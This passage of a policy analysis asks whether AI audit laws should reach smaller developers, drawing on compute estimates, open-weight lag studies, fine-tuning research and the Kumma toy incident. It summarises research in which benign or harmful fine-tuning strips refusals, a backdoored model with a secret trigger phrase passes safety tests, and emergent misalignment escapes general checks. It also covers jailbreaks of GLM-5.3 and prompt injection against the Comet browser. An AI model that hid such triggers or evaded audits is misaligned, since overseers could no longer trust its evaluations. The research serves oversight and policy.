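To show that partial audits are worse than none, Newsom would have needed to establish that people react to them in ways that cause more harm than the audits prevent. For example, a hospital might stop checking its tool because an auditor had approved the AI laboratory, or legislators might consider the problem solved and abandon a broader law. Newsom gave no evidence that people would react in such ways or that the resulting harm would outweigh the benefit of the audits.

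California's experience after the veto counts slightly against the idea that a narrow law prevents a broader one. Senator Wiener complained that the companies building this technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also leaves out every model below the compute threshold. Rejecting the narrow bill therefore did not lead California to cover small, dangerous models, at least in its main frontier law. This is only one case, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto.

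The worry about hospitals is more plausible, because "independently audited" is easy to misread. An AI laboratory could truthfully use the phrase after a compliance audit unrelated to medical notes. But making auditors state prominently what they did not examine would fix this more cheaply than auditing thousands more firms.

Auditing small firms is justified only if some of them pose a serious danger that an audit could find, and no cheaper measure could work as well. This might be true of a ten-person laboratory whose model can break into corporate networks, but it is probably false of a ten-person company that uses a well-known model to summarise meetings. The phrase "smaller developers" covers both, so an argument about the whole group is unlikely to be right.

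### Numbers, burden and enforcement

Most smaller developers and deployers could be exempted from audits after a brief check, and almost nobody proposes auditing them all. The rule that Williams and colleagues sketch would exempt most modifiers after a question or two, though it relies on each firm to answer honestly. A short capability test would exempt most small developers. These checks would address the most obvious objection to covering smaller firms, which is that there are too many of them. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. No regulator could audit them all, and trying to might lower the quality of every audit by spreading the few experts too thinly.

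A better objection is the burden on small firms. A small firm might leave the market, or never enter it, because it could not afford to comply. Without access to the model's weights, it might also be unable to do what the law required. Williams and colleagues would let such a firm update the original developer's documents instead of writing its own, and suggest that developers may need a duty to share what they know. They also point out that exempting small firms can harm them, because an original developer that is responsible for whatever its customers do may forbid modifications altogether or keep those customers' chat logs for long periods.

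Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a firm or person had caused concrete harm by modifying a model. They think this may be partly because reporters seldom learn which model someone used or whether it had been altered. That uncertainty supports requiring firms that modify models to register or report before requiring them to hire an auditor, since regulators would at least learn how many such firms there are and what they do.

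A registration rule would be hardest to enforce against the people it most needs to reach, since someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards to help criminals won't register. The rule would still help a little, because officials could act against that person for failing to register without first proving that the model had hurt anyone. Officials could also enforce the rules through the platforms that host models, since there are far fewer platforms than people who modify models. Williams and colleagues recommend studying this option.

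Legislators could also have regulators audit small developers and deployers only after their systems have caused trouble. The California working group favours systems for reporting serious incidents, partly because a firm bears the cost of a report only when it has an incident. Firms don't always report, even when the law requires it, and the group cites low reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. Where firms do report, the reports would be a cheap way to choose which hospitals or employers to audit. This approach is much less suitable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first report might come after people had died.

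## Whether dangerous capabilities stay with large developers

Auditing only the largest developers makes most sense if dangerous capabilities stay with them long enough for everyone else to prepare. In 2026, other developers have taken about four to seven months to catch up in hacking, the danger that testers have measured best. They have much less money than the leaders, and several have built strong models with compute far below the threshold at which American laws apply.

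### How much compute a capable model takes

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token can be written more exactly as a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Only active parameters are counted because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

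DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24, operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6×10^25 operations and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

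The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3×10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
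| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Half a year after xAI's Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored about the same, apparently with less than one eightieth of the compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is very uncertain, but even if the true figure were a fifth of the estimate, Grok 4 would have taken 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. By these estimates, GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, was below the American threshold. The American laws would still cover OpenAI if it had trained any other model above the threshold, which is one advantage of attaching duties to the company rather than to each model.

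### How many models pass the thresholds

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30 models it believed exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The number above 10^26 is much harder to establish because the largest developers rarely publish the size of their models. For example, Epoch AI's data include no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

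In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The number of firms would be smaller, since one firm can train many models. The forecast still suggests that revenue and spending will soon matter more than compute in deciding which firms need an audit under American rules.

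They also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would take in about 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of audits steady, but it would miss developers who catch up using less compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would have been 5×10^25 operations, and training Kimi K2.5 took about a ninth of that.

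### Training that the estimate leaves out

The rule of thumb works best for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more of their effort into later stages. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later training's share will have risen from about 5% to 55%. These figures cover all of the two companies' compute, so they don't describe any one model. But an outsider who estimates a model's compute from its size and the amount of its pretraining text is probably missing more of the total each year.

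The Chinese company Z.ai showed in August 2026 how much further training can add to a model's abilities. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but trained it for longer and on more varied tasks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers and their methods differed, so the real gain may be smaller. Still, the two releases were about two months apart, and auditors of GLM-5.2 would have learned little about how well its successor could hack.

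Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate answers written by a larger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of such answers takes 9×10^20 operations by the rule of thumb, less than one hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. The total could be well below the EU's threshold even with the small model's own pretraining included. In January 2025 DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

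If lawmakers counted the large model's training compute towards the small model's total, a hobbyist who trained a tiny chatbot on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would also be above the threshold.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

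If copying is important, it supports both sides of the argument about coverage. A developer can gain dangerous capabilities without training a very large model, which is a reason to audit developers below the threshold. But it can copy only what a larger developer lets it query, so large developers can slow it down by detecting its fraudulent accounts. Audits of large developers could check how well they do this.

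### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier model. Epoch AI's similar study of 2023 to late 2025 found a lag of three months.

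These figures may understate the delay. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, perhaps because the developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Large laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves, so a capability may exist for months before the measured delay begins. An auditor with access to unreleased models could measure the delay from an earlier date, which is a good argument for auditing the leading developers.

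Government testers have studied hacking separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues chose for their threshold. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models of February 2026 on the short tasks and a model from November 2025 on the networks. This lag of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 in hacking and one from December 2025 in overall ability. The figure is more credible than a single benchmark would make it, because two governments reached nearly the same answer with partly different tests.

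Testers disagree about whether Chinese models are falling further behind American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it holding fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the overall lag might grow to nine months, as the United States restricts Chinese access to rented chips and American developers defend against distillation.

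All these studies compare the leaders with their closest competitors, serious laboratories such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A ten-person software company would be much further behind if it had to build its own model, but it catches up by downloading someone else's. The short delay is therefore a reason to examine perhaps a dozen fast followers, but only a weak reason to audit hundreds of small firms.

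### Who can afford to use a capability

The price of using a capability also falls quickly after a developer first builds it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $60 in two years. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance.

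Open-weight models are often cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time. On the simulated network attack, Opus 4.5 cost roughly $85 a run and DeepSeek V4 Pro $1.19, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far.

These are the prices of running a model, and training costs may fall at a different rate. A lower running price doesn't make a law cover more developers, but it does let more people misuse a model after its release, so it matters more if a regulator has overlooked the developer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Within that time, people can use a frontier capability at home, where no hosting company can notice.

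### Developers that size thresholds can miss

Chinese open-weight developers are the clearest case. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and a second committee released a joint report, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product without disclosing its origin.

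The chairmen's report argues for reducing American dependence on China, but some of its evidence bears directly on safety. It cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk has not so far covered open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

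A lower threshold alone would do little about this, because an American state would still struggle to enforce it in Beijing. The state has more power over American companies that host these models or build them into products.

Well-funded laboratories with little revenue are easier to reach, but the financial tests exclude some of them by design. Even a strong developer may have little revenue. Z.ai built the most capable open-weight model of June 2026. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Even if Illinois could enforce its law in China, the law would not cover Z.ai, because that revenue is about a fifth of the $500 million threshold. CAISI says Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, the company would not pass the threshold until 2028.

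Outsiders can test Z.ai's models because the company publishes them, but they can't test the models of a laboratory that raises billions and releases nothing. The lack of evidence that such laboratories have dangerous models is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

Makers of biological design models can fall below every threshold. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Counting each letter as a token, the rule of thumb gives about 2.2×10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. A nonprofit may also have little or no revenue. Most frontier AI laws cover only general-purpose models anyway.

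In early 2025 Epoch AI surveyed more than 350 biological models and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Many of the surveyed models need no safeguards because they do something harmless, such as predicting how a known protein folds, so the 3% figure sounds worse than it is. A regulator would first need to know which models could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a size threshold would not identify them.

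### New capabilities still appear first at the largest laboratories

The strongest evidence for auditing only the largest developers is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from beginning to end on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. About two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was also ahead of the trend, but by less. An audit law limited to the largest developers would have covered both companies.

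The followers were still well behind in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's newest model, reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The best models also achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code, on 20 of 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

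Anthropic used the delay to help defenders. Fasano and colleagues, who work for the company, write that its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's analysis supports part of this, finding that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

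It is less clear how much of that increase came from the new model. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the money and the deadline. Defenders would still have needed the delay to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

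Anthropic's researchers think this period ended in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In their tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That would put the delay at just under five months, even for a capability that had arrived well ahead of trend. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its rival's free model look dangerous, but CAISI, which sells no models, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Epoch AI's broader measure of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview at everything.

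Z.ai did hold the weights back for about two weeks to complete security checks. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. But simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in that July.

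### How long a delay would be long enough

The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders can act. A browser maker can send out a fix within weeks, but even that may be too slow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A hospital may take years to replace equipment that no longer gets updates, and developing a new vaccine can take just as long.

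The delay before free models catch up also has to be longer than the interval between audits. Illinois will require an audit every year, so if a large developer trained a model with a dangerous new skill just after its audit, a free model could match it before the next audit. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would be barely frequent enough, given the delays that testers have measured for hacking.

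If smaller developers took two years or more to match a dangerous capability, that would favour auditing only the largest developers. An annual audit would have time to detect the capability, and most defenders would have at least a year to act on the warning. If smaller developers caught up in less than about six months, that would favour examining them directly, since few organisations outside the software industry could prepare in time. For delays between six months and two years, the better choice depends on the danger. One year may be enough for software that updates itself but is far too short for a power grid. These cut-offs are rough judgements, and a better estimate of how long hospitals and utilities take to repair known flaws would improve them more than another benchmark would.

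The time other developers take to match the leaders' hacking capabilities is now almost short enough to justify wider audit coverage. But wider coverage would help only if it reached the developers who are catching up, and the most advanced of those are in China. Halving Illinois's revenue threshold would mostly add American firms that are further behind. Testing the followers' models is easier than auditing the companies. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published its assessment within weeks of the release, without needing Z.ai's permission. CAISI could not learn from this how Z.ai guards an unreleased model, but the main danger from open-weight models begins when their weights become public.

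Nobody has measured the delay between leading developers and their followers as well for biology as for hacking. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results, and there is no accepted biological test for comparing the two groups. If the delay in biology is also about half a year, it is much too short, because immunizing people takes longer than patching software.

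## Whether an audit of a model still holds after others change and deploy it

The law could safely exempt most firms that deploy a large developer's models if an audit of that developer also protected those firms' users. Some findings do still hold after deployment, such as a finding that the developer guards its unreleased models well against theft, which doesn't depend on what a software company does with a model it has licensed. Findings about how a model behaves are much less durable, because any firm that trains the model further can change its behaviour, often without meaning to.

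### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In an early experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned two models that are now long out of date, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5.

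| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary requests and helpful answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (another such collection) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

The last row shows what someone could do on purpose, for less than 20 cents in the case of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first two rows matter more for deciding whom to audit, because companies routinely fine-tune on ordinary data. If an auditor had approved GPT-3.5 Turbo at 5.5%, that figure would no longer have described the model the customer was using. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the original 5.5%.

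Later work has found similar effects. *DataShield* (2026) reports that a model can still recognise a harmful request after harmless fine-tuning, but becomes more inclined to comply with requests in general. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87% in models that process sound. The 87% figure is close to a worst case, because the researchers had filtered the harmless recordings to find the most damaging ones.

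Adapting a model doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. So a regulator can't tell whether the hospital's software company has made its model less safe without testing that company's version.

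Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that the software company is usually best placed to run that test, because the damage exists only in the version it is using. Their tool runs seven safety benchmarks on a fine-tuned model and offers repairs, some of which take seconds. They don't treat a higher refusal rate as proof of safety, since a model can also refuse too much.

When a model stops refusing harmful requests, the risk depends on who can use it. If only doctors use it, to write discharge notes, the fact that it will now explain fraud will probably hurt nobody, because criminals have easier ways to get a model that does. Qi and colleagues give the more worrying example of a chatbot for high school students whose developer assumes the original safeguards still work and never checks.

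### Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on topics unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. A model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

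*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results outside programming, from training on incorrect advice in several fields. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. This is a problem for a company that trains on medical answers, because a reviewer is more likely to miss a plausible mistake than advice never to see a doctor.

Doctors' own notes may be less risky as training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, while question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from the same content did. But companies often convert their records into such pairs before training.

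The effect is also easy for an auditor to miss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, so a short list of questions may cover only areas where the model still behaves well. A company's attempt to fix the problem can make it harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after further harmless training, the misbehaviour no longer appeared in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. To find it, an auditor would need to know what data the company had trained on, which no audit of the original developer would reveal.

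### When the developer attacks its own model first

A developer can anticipate some of these changes by making them itself before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it was about to publish. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

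The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

The training substantially improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by a point on that one. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's best open model. In hacking, training on 264 practice challenges made little difference, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model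 Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

This kind of finding holds up much better than one about refusals. If a model can't do something even after experts have spent heavily on teaching it, a customer who removes its refusals won't change that. But the finding can still stop being true. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They attributed most of its hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which later training can correct. Z.ai's two releases on the same base model had very different hacking scores, which shows how quickly that can happen.

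Few developers run, or at least publish, such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with reported tests of this kind before release. Requiring these tests for every large open release and having an auditor check them is probably the most an audit of the original developer can do for people who will use altered copies.

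### Safeguards that are meant to survive

Developers can't yet build safeguards that nobody can train away, so they still need to predict every modification. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on each of 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method, looking for versions that had lost their safeguards but kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge.

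Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more specific and convincing help with harmful requests. These models had no more than 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of defences whose inventors reported that they resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. The review found that when other people attacked these defences, they held up for only several hundred steps.

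Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Methods that do this after training tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them. Filtering the material out of the training data looked more promising when O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that it made models resistant to tampering. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging an unfiltered model's parameters reproduced that resistance with few resources, so the filtering may have contributed little or nothing to it.

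For now, an auditor should assume that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. This assumption also applies to the followers' models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Access through an interface and downloaded weights

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen a customer's training data, mix in its own safety examples, test the customised model before the customer can use it, and filter requests and answers with separate software that fine-tuning doesn't affect. It can also end the customer's access. Hossain and colleagues note that defences which act during or after fine-tuning assume this kind of central control. A developer can't take any of these steps once people have downloaded the model.

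A developer's control over the interface doesn't guarantee that an audit will still hold, though. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and as far as they could tell, nothing they uploaded triggered its checks. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no toxic content raised the model's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. They told OpenAI before publishing, and the company may well have closed these gaps since.

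They also showed how a dishonest customer could get a harmful model past a test done after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned version gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test requests, which looks acceptable, but to 63.3% when the same requests ended with three secret words. Testing after fine-tuning is therefore a good way to find accidental safety problems but is much less effective at finding sabotage.

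For closed models, an auditor can examine these controls at the large developer. The auditor could ask how many customised models the developer tested last year, how many failed, and how long it took to act on complaints. Such an audit would give thousands of small customers some protection without anyone auditing them individually. Nothing comparable exists for open-weight models. If the law is to place duties on any fine-tuners, the case is strongest for those who modify downloaded weights, because audits of large developers protect them least.

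### What the makers of agents disclose

Many deployers use a model without retraining it, but they connect it to tools, write its instructions and decide what it may do without human approval. These choices can make a well-behaved model dangerous. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued what the makers of 30 prominent AI agents had made public about them by the end of 2025. Apart from the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers, which run their own models, most of these companies relied mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

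Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The four agents with safety reports about the agent itself were all made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. So the best-documented agents come from companies that frontier laws would cover anyway.

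Companies may have run tests that the index doesn't show, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information, and just four companies gave substantive comments when asked for corrections. The index also provides little evidence about whether smaller firms do better or worse, because it included an agent only if it attracted a lot of public interest or came from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. It left out agents built for a single field, such as law.

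An audit of the model supplier would miss some of the risks in Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks for its user. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet might treat text on a malicious web page as commands. An auditor at the supplier could measure how easily the model can be manipulated this way in general. But Perplexity decides which of the user's accounts the browser can reach and whether it asks before acting, and these decisions determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing.

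They warn that documents that describe only the underlying model may give regulators and buyers "false assurance." But they also see an advantage in so many agents depending on so few models, since evaluators can concentrate on understanding those models well. That supports auditing the large developers first, but not treating the results as an assessment of Comet.

### The teddy bear

In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, published its tests of four AI toys. One was Kumma, a talking bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025) reported that Kumma gave details about how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. Some of the conversations lasted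 up to an hour, according to AFP.

Someone could have noticed the fault at several points, starting with OpenAI's training of GPT-4o. An auditor at that stage would probably have found nothing wrong, because GPT-4o was a general-purpose model and frank answers about sex or matches can be appropriate for an adult. The audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act concern catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't have examined such answers.

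The next chance came when OpenAI supplied the model to FoloToy, a toymaker. OpenAI's rules forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors, and the company told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that it monitors and enforces them. Yet it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report. An auditor examining OpenAI's oversight of its customers could have asked how it identifies those that make children's products and what it then checks. Such an audit of a large firm could have protected a small firm's customers, but only if the law or the contract had put customer oversight within the audit's scope.

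FoloToy had the best chance to catch the fault, before it sold the bear. Someone needed to talk to Kumma for an hour about things that children shouldn't hear from a toy. PIRG did roughly that without non-public information, so an ordinary product test, like those toymakers already do for choking hazards, would have caught the fault without a safety audit in the strict sense. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that PIRG's researchers conceded a child would be unlikely to use some of their words or to ask follow-up questions as an adult would. They were still surprised at how readily the bear introduced new explicit ideas.

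FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced its own "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers OpenAI blocks it*. Fox News' *company restores ai teddy bear sales after safety scare* reported that the company then put its teddy bear, Kumma, back on sale with what it described as new safeguards and better filters. AFP later found that FoloToy described Kumma on its website as now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

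The toymaker's switch to another model supplier shows how little a developer can achieve by cutting off a customer. OpenAI's suspension protected children only from a toy that used OpenAI's model. After the switch, even a perfect audit of OpenAI would have revealed nothing about Kumma. A requirement to test the finished toy would have applied whichever model it used.

### How a weak rule for small firms can lower safety

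Rules for downstream firms have risks of their own. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a rule which falls only on such firms can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all. Their players are a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They move in this order:

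1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, β₁.

Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. Otherwise, in the simplest version, their profits are:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

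specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each unit of safety costs more than the one before.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each firm adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5.

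Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current 0.5. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the law forces the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it barely stays in business. The developer is better off, but the product's safety has fallen to 0.49.

Safety falls further with a weaker rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. The table applies the paper's formulas to four rules, all with the equal split.

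| Minimum required | Safety after the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
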